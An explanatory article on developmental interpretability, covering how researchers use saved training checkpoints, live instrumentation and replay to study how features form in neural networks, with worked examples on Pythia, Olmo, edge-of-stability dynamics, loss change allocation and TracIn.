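# Studying how neural networks form features: saved checkpoints and measurements taken during training

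## Checkpoints, live measurements and features

A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, with fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training changes the weights a little at a time, often over hundreds of thousands of updates. The network learns to represent properties of its input, called features, that nobody programmed in. For example, a language model learns to represent whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

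Researchers study how features form using copies of the network that developers saved during training and measurements that extra code records as training runs. Some call this field developmental interpretability to distinguish it from the more common practice of analyzing a finished network. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) likens analyzing a finished network to studying the anatomy of a mature organism, and studying training to embryology.

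### A training step, worked through

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject is "keys", but a model could wrongly favor "is" because the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A language model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and training has to raise the score of "are" above that of "is".

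Each part of the network turns the prompt into a list of numbers called an activation. The last activation is the final hidden state. The model scores tokens using a matrix called the readout, which has one row of weights per token. To score a token, it multiplies the final hidden state and that token's row entry by entry and adds up the results.

In Pythia-1B, a public research model with about a billion weights, the hidden state has 2,048 entries, but two entries with invented values are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose that early in training the prompt produces the hidden state (1, 0.2), and that the second entry tends to be slightly positive after plural subjects and slightly negative after singular ones. The row for "are" is (0.5, 0) and the row for "is" is (1, 0), since "is" is more common. The scores are then 0.5 for "are" and 1 for "is". If these were the only two words, the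 usual formula for turning scores into probabilities would give "are" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 0.38.

The training text continues with "are". The loss, a measure of how poor the prediction was, is −ln 0.38, about 0.97. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the readout, this moves the correct word's row towards the hidden state and the other rows away from it. With a learning rate (which scales the move) of 0.1, the row for "are" becomes (0.562, 0.012), the row for "is" becomes (0.938, −0.012), and the probability of "are" rises to 0.41.

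Each such update is called a training step. In practice, a step averages over a batch of many texts. In Pythia, a batch holds about two million tokens.

The small change in the second entries is the start of a feature. Training on a sentence with a singular subject, whose hidden state is (1, −0.2) and whose next word is "is", pushes the first entries of the two rows in the opposite direction. It pushes the second entries in the same direction as before, up for "are" and down for "is". Over many sentences, the changes to the first entries largely cancel while those to the second entries add up, so the readout comes to depend on whether the subject is singular or plural. Once the two rows differ this way, gradient updates to the earlier layers also strengthen the plural signal in the hidden state.

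Large models rarely follow the bare gradient. An optimizer such as Adam keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of recent gradients g, and v, of their squares. At each step

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

and the weight then moves by −η·m / (√v + ε), where η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how long the averages remember, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages during the earliest steps.) These averages are the optimizer state. Two copies of a model with identical weights but different averages will take different next steps, so anyone who wants to continue a run exactly needs the averages as well as the weights.

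### Features and the tools for finding them

In the invented example, the plural feature is in a single entry. In real networks, one unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, a weighted mix of many entries. The feature is present to the extent that an activation points in that direction.

Researchers use a probe to look for a feature they already have in mind. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. He and colleagues fitted one to predict "singular" or "plural" from the hidden states for 320 simple agreement prompts, balanced between the two labels. They tested it only on prompts whose subject nouns did not appear in its training data, so that it could not succeed by memorising nouns.

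A good score shows that the information is present, but Kendiukhov stresses that it doesn't show whether the network uses it. For the keys prompt, for example, Pythia-1B's own readout at training step 1,000 ranks "is" above "are". When He and colleagues fed the same hidden state into the readout from the end of training, "are" ranked higher.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller model that turns an activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by its entry in z. It is trained to rebuild x accurately while using few nonzero entries. Each direction is a candidate feature, which the researcher names by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one direction might respond mostly to plural subjects.

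The names given to features should be treated with caution. In a position paper discussed below, Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks with random weights. A copy of the network from step 0 is therefore a useful control.

### Checkpoint analysis, instrumentation and replay

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one training step. Engineers save checkpoints mainly so that training can resume after a machine crashes. The training library that *XLM* (2025) documents stores weights, optimizer state and training progress for this purpose, and it can delete most of the older copies to save disk space. A full checkpoint holds everything needed to resume training exactly, including the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data, but many published checkpoints hold only the weights.

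Checkpoint analysis means studying a training run afterwards from these copies. In the keys example, a researcher loads the copies from step 1,000, step 2,000 and so on, feeds each one the same prompts, fits a probe to each and plots the probes' accuracy. Instrumentation means adding code that records internal quantities during training. The code is usually a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the network computes its output or its gradient. A hook on the readout could log, at every step, the size of the current batch's gradient for the "are" row.

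The two approaches differ in when the researcher chooses what to measure. With saved checkpoints, the researcher can choose after training. Neel Nanda's post *200 COP in MI analysing training dynamics* describes a study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. The researchers first worked out how a small trained network did its task, then used that to derive a measure of progress, which they tracked through training. They could hardly have specified this measure before they understood the finished network. With live measurements, the researcher must choose before the run, and a quantity that nobody logged is lost unless someone can compute it again.

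Live measurements can also be taken more often than checkpoints. Checkpoints of a large model take up a lot of storage, so developers save them only at intervals, while a hook can record a few numbers at every training step.

Saved checkpoints let a researcher choose what to measure after training, but they are usually spaced further apart than live measurements. These two properties don't have to go together. A developer can save the weights at every step for a short stretch where a change seems likely, and many instrumented runs log a metric only once every thousand steps. When planning a run, it helps to consider what to record separately from how often to record it, because more frequent logging doesn't help a researcher who logged the wrong quantity.

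Replay falls between saved checkpoints and live measurements. The researcher restarts training from a full checkpoint, feeds in the same batches in the same order and adds new hooks. The researcher can then choose what to measure after the original run has ended, and still measure the replayed steps as often as with live measurements.

| Approach | When the researcher chooses the measurement | Spacing of readings | What it requires |
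|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint analysis | After the run | Saved steps only | Saved weights |
| Instrumentation | Before the run | As fine as every step | Control of the training run |
| Replay | After the run | As fine as every step, within the stretch re-run | A full checkpoint, the training code and the data order |

A project can use all of them. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) reports on thirteen runs of nanoGPT, a compact program for training small language models. The instrumented runs saved their inputs, gradients, Adam states and weight updates. The researchers then restarted from exact checkpoints with one change, such as pausing the weight updates, and measured how it affected when a capability formed. These restarts are called forked runs, and researchers can use them to test causes, whereas a plain replay only lets them observe training. Recording this much is practical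 for very small models.

### Why study formation at all

Most interpretability research studies only the finished network, which is easier to obtain than a record of its training. The best-known case against this practice is Naomi Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*. Saphra told Quanta Magazine (2025) that training dynamics was a "weird topic nobody was really interested in" when she began studying it. Her essay compares training to evolution. The human tailbone is easier to explain as an evolutionary leftover than as a working part. Similarly, a structure inside a trained network may be a remnant of an early stage of training, or a side effect of it, and someone who sees only the finished network can easily invent a purpose for it.

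One of Saphra's examples concerns syntax. Researchers had found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical tree also have similar internal representations. This could mean that the model processes sentences hierarchically, but words such as "football" and "match" also often occur together, and frequency alone might make their representations similar. Saphra thinks the models' development helps decide between these explanations. Early in training, the models encode mostly local information, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when those can build on short, familiar phrases. This pattern fits the hierarchical explanation better.

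She also describes how her group trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which generalised differently. The group suspected that runs became trapped in one cluster or another, but one cluster might instead have held slower runs that would have moved to the other with more training. The final models alone could not distinguish between these explanations. Several checkpoints from each run mostly supported the first, because models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some others did cross over.

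*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-authored, broadens the argument. It objects to treating unwanted behaviour only after training, through fine-tuning and filters, without asking why the behaviour arose. It calls for a science that would let researchers predict a model's properties from its training setup, intervene when a run is going wrong and eventually design training to produce chosen properties.

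Their clearest example of a misread structure is the selective neuron, which responds to one class of input. Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons, which had looked like a promising basis for explaining networks, harm performance. Ranadive and colleagues later found that they arise early in training and merely persist afterward.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a structure that mattered earlier in training. Chen's *Misleading Endpoints* describes a structure that appears unrelated to performance at the end of training but had a causal role in what the model learned near the start. Biderman and colleagues recount an experiment by Chen's group on internal syntactic structure, which appears suddenly during training. The group changed when it appeared and confirmed that it caused a later jump in grammatical ability. This intervention is stronger evidence of causation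 than two curves that rise together.

There is also a good case for studying the finished model, since that is the one people deploy, and anyone deciding whether to release it needs to know what it does now. Saphra concedes that static analysis can support simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to some property or that some information remains accessible. She also concedes that watching training does not establish causes, which takes interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists developmental interpretability as one of six research orientations.

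How much a model's training history adds also depends on how sensitive its final behaviour is to the details of training, which the post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* calls path dependence. If small changes to a run hardly affect how the model generalises, the history adds less. Saphra's clusters suggest that the details of training can matter, at least for fine-tuned text classifiers.

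Biderman and colleagues respond to the objection that developers under pressure to deploy cannot wait for a theory. They agree that short-term fixes are often necessary and want the study of training to supplement them. Their programme is still mostly a plan, however. They say that researchers routinely predict a model's loss, but that extending these predictions to capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour remains the challenge. The case for studying formation is strongest when someone claims to know why a structure exists or what it is for. Researchers can often show that a finished model contains some piece of information without studying how it formed.

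### What public checkpoints made possible

For years, this work was mostly impossible for anyone who did not train their own models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared the public model suites of the time by the fewest checkpoints available for any model in each suite. The minimum was one for GPT-2, two for OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. Pythia provided 154 for each of its 16 models, closely spaced early in training and evenly spaced after that. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each trained once on a standard text collection and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and a published script rebuilds the exact batch for any training step.

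This let outsiders ask new kinds of question. The Pythia paper found that in models of 2.8 billion weights and above, accuracy on a task began to correlate with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training data only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. It also reported less gender bias after the last 7% and 21% of some runs were retrained with most pronouns switched to feminine forms. The paper found that a passage's position in the training order had no effect on whether the model memorised it, but according to the 2026 position paper, later work with better methods found that models memorise late material more readily.

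Pythia's data order was public from the start, but its optimizer states took longer to release. EleutherAI, which created Pythia, did not at first serve the full checkpoints at scale because they were large and it expected little demand. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* now provides them for the one-billion-weight model, including Adam's averages. An unsigned web page, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, reports that Pythia's other native repositories also contain optimizer files, and that the files it sampled include random-number state, but these claims need checking before anyone relies on them. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* adds repeat runs from different random seeds, with data information for each seed, so researchers can see whether a feature forms at the same time in different runs.

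The open suites of 2025 and 2026 are larger and cover more of training. The institute Ai2 releases its Olmo models with intermediate checkpoints, reproducible training recipes and the preference data for later training stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses about forty Olmo 3 checkpoints from three successive stages of training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which abilities emerge in nine models from the Olmo, Pythia and LLM360 projects. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of multimodal models, lists major intermediate checkpoints, a separate checkpoint for each post-training stage, the full training code and all the training datasets.

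Older models are sometimes better than newer ones for studying early training. To study the first thousand steps closely, He and colleagues chose Pythia and OLMo 2. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000 of its first stage, and SmolLM3, an open model from 2025, has one every 40,000 steps.

Documentation can also get worse from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases on 24 points of pretraining disclosure. All 14 fully open releases provided training code and enough information about the data to replicate it. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained three points and lost three others, including the one for reporting how much computing the final training run used.

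In a release announcement, "intermediate checkpoints" can mean just the weights or everything needed to continue training exactly. Weights are enough for probes and sparse autoencoders. A researcher who plans to replay training on Olmo 3 or Apertus 1.5 should first check the repositories for the optimizer files, the random-number state, and a record of which batch was used at each step. An open dataset alone doesn't provide that record, and training on the same texts in a different order produces a different run.

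## What saved weights can and cannot reveal

What a researcher can recover from a training run depends on what its developers kept. The last column of the table again uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and the readout's row of weights for "are".

| What the developers kept | What a researcher can compute | In the keys example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at one step | Activations, loss and loss gradients on any chosen text | Whether the hidden state carries the plural signal at step 1,000 |
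| Weights at two steps | The net change in every weight | How far the "are" row moved between steps 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Weights and the data order | The gradient on the batch that training used next | Which way that batch pushed the "are" row |
| A full checkpoint, with the data and training code | The update that training made next | How far the "are" row moved at that step |
| A record of every step, or a replay from a full checkpoint | The path between two checkpoints | Whether the row moved steadily or back and forth |

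With only the saved weights, a researcher can run the network on any text and compute the loss and its gradient. The gradient depends on the text, so to reproduce the one that training used, the researcher needs the batch that came next. If the network uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, the researcher also needs the random-number state.

Computing the correct gradient is not enough to recover the update, because an optimizer such as Adam also uses gradients from earlier batches. Suppose Adam's β₁ is 0.9, its average gradient m for one weight is −0.5, and the new batch gives that weight a gradient of +0.1. The new average is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.44, so the weight goes up, although the new gradient alone would push it down. Someone who had the weights and the batch but not the optimizer state would get the direction wrong.

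There is one shortcut. If the developers saved the weights at two consecutive steps, subtracting one copy from the other gives the update directly.

### Movement that cancels between checkpoints

When the two saved copies are further apart in training, subtracting the earlier one from the later one gives the sum of all the updates between them. Updates in opposite directions cancel in that sum.

Take a model with a single weight θ and the loss ½aθ², where a is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is aθ, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

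θ ← θ − ηaθ = (1 − ηa)θ.

If η is exactly 2/a, the multiplier is −1, and a weight that starts at +1 alternates between +1 and −1 forever. A developer who saves every second step finds θ = +1 in every file and concludes that the weight has stopped moving, although it moves by 2 at every step. The loss curve doesn't show the movement either, since the loss is a/2 at both positions. Saving every third step gives +1, −1, +1, which looks like an oscillation that repeats every six steps instead of every two.

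The saved files do contain one clue, the nonzero gradient a at θ = +1. A weight with a sizeable gradient should be changing. A researcher who also knows the learning rate could calculate the next step and discover the jump. This is much harder to notice in a network with a billion weights and a different batch at every step.

The oscillation persists only at one exact learning rate, so the example may look contrived. At 1.9/a the multiplier is −0.9 and the oscillation dies away, while at 2.1/a the multiplier is −1.1 and the oscillation grows without limit.

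### The edge of stability

Real networks drift towards this threshold during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent. Every step uses all the training examples, so none of the movement comes from random variation between batches. They tracked the sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Sharpness plays the role of a in the one-weight example, and gradient descent on a quadratic loss becomes unstable when it exceeds 2/η.

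One of their networks had two hidden layers and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The learning rate was 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. Once sharpness had climbed to 200, the researchers recorded the position of the weights along the sharpest direction at every step. It swung back and forth by growing amounts, and after about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. Training would then have diverged on a truly quadratic loss, but here the loss kept falling over the long run, with many short-lived rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold. They named this regime the edge of stability.

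*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains much of why training can continue despite large swings along the sharpest direction. According to the paper, these swings reduce the sharpness, an effect that a quadratic approximation leaves out. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings shrink, and the sharpness can rise again. The paper derives an equation for the training path with the swings averaged out, and this "central flow" accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network.

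The averaged path of the weights is smooth, so widely spaced checkpoints can probably follow it to within the size of the oscillation at the moment of saving. But this path differs from the one the weights would have taken without oscillating, so oscillations too fast to appear in the checkpoints still affect the slow movement that the checkpoints record.

Both papers mainly study full-batch training, which nobody uses for large language models. The 2021 paper reports that the sharpness does not settle at any fixed value with small random batches. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed a wider definition of the edge of stability and tested it at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a local quadratic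 approximation and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. They first compensated for directions in which the loss curves downwards, since these make the simulation diverge at any learning rate. If the simulation began to diverge at about the run's actual learning rate, they counted the run as at the edge.

Most of the checkpoints shown were at the edge, but the regime disappeared when batches were small enough or after large enough cuts to the learning rate. Some runs were well past the edge. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulations became unstable at only about a tenth of the learning rate in use, and these runs ended with a higher loss.

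The simulation shows that a language model is close to the threshold. A saved checkpoint can therefore indicate that a run is prone to oscillate, provided it includes the optimizer state, but it cannot show the weights swinging from step to step. The direct recordings of those swings here come from much smaller networks.

### Splitting the change in loss among the weights

With a record of every step, a researcher can ask which weights were responsible for lowering the loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, proposed a method for this called Loss Change Allocation. It starts from the fact that for a small step, the change in loss is roughly the gradient times the movement, added up over all the weights:

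L(θ_{t+1}) − L(θ_t) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · (θ_{t+1,i} − θ_{t,i}).

The term for weight i is its allocation at that step. If the gradient for a weight is 0.3 and the weight moves by −0.01, its allocation is −0.003, so its movement lowered the loss by about 0.003. A positive allocation means that the movement raised the loss. The gradient is computed over the whole training set, while the movement is the optimizer's update after one batch. A weight's total contribution is the sum of its allocations over all steps, and a layer's is the sum of its weights' contributions.

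Two distant checkpoints are enough to calculate the total change in loss between them, but not how much each weight contributed, because that depends on the path the weights took. Suppose the loss is 1 − θ₁θ₂, and both weights are 0 in the first checkpoint and 1 in the second. If θ₁ moved first, the loss stayed at 1 until θ₂ moved, so the whole decrease is attributed to θ₂. If θ₂ moved first, the whole decrease is attributed to θ₁. If they moved together, it is split equally between them.

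Saving the weights at every step doesn't entirely solve the problem, as the one-weight example shows. At θ = +1 the gradient is a and the update is −2, so the formula predicts that the loss will change by −2a, but the true change is zero. On the way back the prediction is again −2a, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Lan and colleagues saw the same kind of error in real networks. Using the simple formula at every step, they overestimated the total fall in loss by 75% to more than 4,000%, depending on the network and optimizer.

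To correct this, they averaged the gradient over the step, weighting its values at the start, midpoint and end in the ratio 1:4:1 (Simpson's rule), and subdivided the step where necessary. In the example, this gives (a + 4 × 0 − a)/6 = 0, which is correct. In their experiments, it brought the total error below 0.3%.

When the method was applied to two networks trained on handwritten digits and two trained on CIFAR-10, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss at a given step lowered it, averaged over training. In the CIFAR-10 networks, weights reversed direction about every seven steps on average, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would miss well over a hundred reversals per weight.

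In ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, changes to the first and last layers consistently raised the loss overall across ten runs. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values gave a lower final loss. The researchers suspected that this layer was responding slightly too late to changes in the others. When they lowered its momentum, so that its updates relied less on old gradients, its effect on the loss improved almost in proportion to the reduction.

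These results come from small image classifiers in 2019, and there is no strong reason to expect the same percentages in a language model. Computing time also limits how far the method can scale. For ResNet-20, which has about 273,000 weights, the gradient calculations took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, or more than a day for the 5,000 steps.

Later researchers have mostly used coarser versions. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) adds up each weight's allocations over an interval of updates. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra changed the method more in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025). Their version, POLCA, divides the loss change among chosen directions in weight space instead of individual weights, and does so separately for each example. It also corrects for curvature, because the loss curves strongly along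 those directions. They then group examples whose loss falls at similar times along the same direction, on the theory that they depend on the same newly learned skill.

One test of POLCA used a 9-million-weight model learning to add three-digit numbers, with readings every 20 steps. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves failed to isolate the skill of carrying a digit, since only 51% of the examples in the best group involved a carry. The best group was 79% carries when examples were grouped by allocations to individual weights, and 97% with POLCA. Because these figures describe only the best group from each method, a method that makes many groups has more chances to score well. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn a distinct skill without a visible change in its loss curve. In a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found more specific groups, such as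 one for predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

Measurements taken 20 steps apart cannot show oscillation from one step to the next, and POLCA isn't designed to detect it. Kangaslahti and colleagues filter out oscillation by discarding directions along which the average loss rises over training. This may remove useful information, because they also cite work by Rosenfeld and Risteski that traced oscillations on different examples to features a person can recognise. Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that larger models may force researchers to use sparser checkpoints, which would weaken the signal.

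### TracIn's sum over checkpoints

Some quantities that depend on every training step can be approximated from a few steps. The best-known attempt is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. It estimates how much one training example helped the model with another, such as how much a sentence containing "the dogs near the gate are" helped with the keys prompt.

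The ideal version is simple to state. Each time training uses the first example, measure how much the loss on the second one falls, and add up these falls. For plain gradient descent on one example at a time, the fall at a step is approximately

η · ∇ℓ(w, z) · ∇ℓ(w, z′),

where z is the training example, z′ is the example of interest, and the product of the gradients is large when both examples push the weights in the same direction. With gradients (0.2, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.1) and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimated fall is 0.1 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.005.

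Computing this at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so Pruthi and colleagues compute the same product at each saved checkpoint and add up the results. This assumes that training uses every example once between checkpoints, that the learning rate stays constant during that time, and that the gradients at the next checkpoint resemble those at the step that used the example.

Tests of TracIn are fairly encouraging. In a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, the gradient formula's estimates for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. This doesn't contradict the enormous errors that Lan and colleagues found, because correlation ignores scale. An estimate that is always ten times too large can correlate perfectly. TracIn may therefore rank training examples well even if it estimates the total change in loss poorly. Adding checkpoints, especially checkpoints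 from periods when the loss was falling fast, brought the sum over checkpoints closer to the sum over steps.

Their main application also relied on ranking. They mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by their influence on their own loss. The top fifth of the list contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two rival methods. But the choice of checkpoints affects which errors the method finds. With an early checkpoint, it found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and with a later one, it found more of the mislabelled trucks.

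The approximation fails when the gradients change a lot between checkpoints. Suppose a sentence helps the model learn plural agreement at step 1,200 and the next checkpoint is at step 2,000. If the model has learned agreement by then, both gradients are close to zero and the sentence gets almost no credit for its contribution.

Language-model training also fits the other assumptions poorly. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the ideal version's assumptions of single-example batches and plain gradient descent unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues extend the formula to larger batches and say it needs changing for optimizers such as Adam. If a model trains on a document only once, the true sum has a single term, but the checkpoint version adds a term for every saved copy, including copies from long before or after the model trained on it. Pruthi and colleagues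 also offer an interpretation that fits this case better, in which the score is a useful estimate of what the example would have done if training had used it at each of those checkpoints, not of what it did during the actual run.

### Questions chosen after training

The checkpoint version of TracIn has an advantage over the ideal version, which is calculated during training and so requires researchers to choose the example of interest before training begins. With saved weights, someone can notice a strange prediction years later and then look for the training examples behind it.

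The same goes for measurements that nobody had developed when the model was trained. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpness keeps rising in large language models, as it does in small networks. Calculating sharpness directly would have taken too much computation, and most earlier studies had stopped at around 10 million weights. They instead used critical sharpness, 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. (In the one-weight example η_c is 2/a, so the critical sharpness is a.) They find η_c by trying steps of different lengths, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. In public OLMo 2 checkpoints of up to 7 billion weights, they found that sharpness did keep rising, both in pretraining and in the shorter stage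 after it.

The method needs the direction of the update. A researcher who has only the weights, rather than a full checkpoint, must substitute another direction, such as the gradient on some chosen text. The result then describes the curvature in that direction, which may not be the one training took.

Researchers can also use old checkpoints to test the methods themselves. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, examined what it means when two examples have similar gradients, the similarity TracIn relies on. They rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice, and compared gradients at ten checkpoints each from OLMo and Pythia, as well as in several finished models. Examples from different benchmarks had similar gradients when they shared an answer format (about 0.4 on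 a scale where 1 is identical, after correcting for noise), while examples from the same benchmark in different formats had a similarity near zero. This pattern held from the earliest checkpoints onward. The study used short question-and-answer examples of the kind found in fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to ordinary pretraining text. Still, a high TracIn score between two sentences about plural subjects might reflect the form of the sentences more than any shared feature for number.

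## Choosing when to save checkpoints

After a training run ends, researchers can still ask new questions about it, but they can't change the steps at which its developers saved the weights. Suppose the developers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and a probe finds a feature at step 5,000 but not at step 4,000. The feature first appeared somewhere between the two. Guessing the midpoint, step 4,500, gives an error of at most 500 steps, and 250 on average if the feature was equally likely to appear at any step in the gap.

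A structure that forms and then disappears may leave no trace in the saved files. If it lasts w steps and is equally likely to start anywhere in the gap, the probability that at least one checkpoint falls within its lifetime is

min(1, w/Δ).

If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a structure that lasts 300 steps appears in a checkpoint only if it starts within the 300 steps before that checkpoint, so the chance of finding it is 30%.

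The same formula applies to the order of two events. If one feature forms 300 steps before another, there is a 30% chance that a checkpoint falls between them. Otherwise both first appear in the same checkpoint, and nobody can tell which came first.

Finding a feature in only one checkpoint is weak evidence that it exists, because a probe or sparse autoencoder can find one by chance. A structure that lasts w steps is certain to appear in at least n checkpoints only if the spacing Δ is no larger than w/n, so guaranteeing that a 300-step structure appears three times requires a checkpoint at least every 100 steps. A structure that appears in exactly k consecutive checkpoints lasted between (k − 1)Δ and (k + 1)Δ steps. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a structure that appears in only one could have lasted any number of steps up to almost 2,000.

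All of this assumes that the structure's timing is unrelated to the checkpoint schedule, which may not be true across repeated runs. If a structure always forms around step 1,200 and is gone by step 1,500, checkpoints every 1,000 steps will miss it in every run. Shifting the saved steps by a different amount in each run would avoid this.

### Pythia's schedule

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. The first 11 were saved at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and the other 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives the batch size as 2.1 million tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens and the whole run covers about 300 billion.

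| Part of training | Gap between checkpoints | Gap in tokens | Chance of finding a 300-step structure that starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 512 | 1 to 256 steps | 2 million to 540 million | 100% |
| Steps 512 to 1,000 | 488 steps | 1.0 billion | 61% |
| Steps 1,000 to 143,000 | 1,000 steps | 2.1 billion | 30% |

The early gaps between checkpoints are the widest relative to how long the model has already trained. The amount of training doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000, with nothing saved in between. Late in the run, each checkpoint has less than 1% more training than the one before.

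Every checkpoint in this schedule except the one from step 1 falls on an even-numbered step. A weight that alternates between +1 and −1 at each step, as in the one-weight example earlier, would therefore have the same value in 153 of the 154 files. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are also the only consecutive checkpoints, so a researcher can recover only the first two updates individually from the weights alone. Developers could fix both problems by also saving the step after each scheduled checkpoint, which would roughly double the storage needed.

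Tokens are better than steps for comparing model suites, because batch sizes differ. In a survey of public suites by He and colleagues, SmolLM3's checkpoint interval of 40,000 steps comes to about 94 billion tokens, nearly a third of Pythia's full training run. The first intermediate checkpoint of TinyLlama, another small open model, comes after 10 billion tokens, by which point Pythia already has 15 checkpoints.

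### Two events that fall between checkpoints

He and colleagues found that Pythia's readout reorganises between steps 512 and 1,621, about 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Both edges come from the method, because the researchers compared windows of one preset width, in which the step count roughly triples, and started every window at a checkpoint. Only two checkpoints, from steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the window they selected. Twenty of the 21 dictionaries they fitted to Pythia's readouts gave the same window, but all of them used the same 32 checkpoints, so this agreement doesn't narrow down the edges.

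The learning rate finished its initial rise, called warmup, at step 1,430. No checkpoints were saved between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the public files cannot show whether the reorganisation ended before or after warmup did.

To locate the edges, a researcher would need new checkpoints, either from replaying Pythia from a full checkpoint or from training a similar model. Running from step 256 to step 2,000 and saving every 25 steps would produce about 70 checkpoints and take 1.2% as much training as the original run. The researcher would also have to define an edge, for example as the first step at which the readout changes at twice its later average rate. A gradual change has no exact start, so the researcher should check whether the result holds with other thresholds.

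The formation of induction heads poses a similar problem. An induction head is a component that continues repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, it predicts B the next time A appears. According to earlier work cited by He and colleagues, induction heads form roughly 1–2% of the way through training in large models. In Pythia this would be between steps 1,430 and 2,860, and the only checkpoint in that range is from step 2,000.

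Another estimate of the window's length is about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 1,200 Pythia steps. It also comes from other models, so it may not apply to Pythia. A window that long is certain to contain one Pythia checkpoint and has about a 20% chance of containing two. From those checkpoints, a researcher could tell that induction heads had formed by a certain step, but could learn very little about how they formed.

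### Using only some of the saved checkpoints

Researchers often analyse far fewer checkpoints than are available, because each one may need its own activations and sparse autoencoder. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) mostly uses six Pythia checkpoints, from steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used seven, with none between steps 0 and 1,000. They found that 37 of the 51 lasting features in Pythia-160M were already present at step 1,000. They could have dated these features more closely by using the ten public checkpoints between those steps.

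Leaving out early checkpoints can also change what an analysis finds about later training. He et al. tested this with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders fitted jointly to several checkpoints. They fitted one to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-1B starting at step 0, and another to 32 starting at step 256. In the first, 24% of the features peaked early and then faded, compared with 0.02% in the second. The first crosscoder's features still showed this fading when the researchers looked only at step 256 onwards, so the second crosscoder's shorter coverage of training doesn't fully explain the difference.

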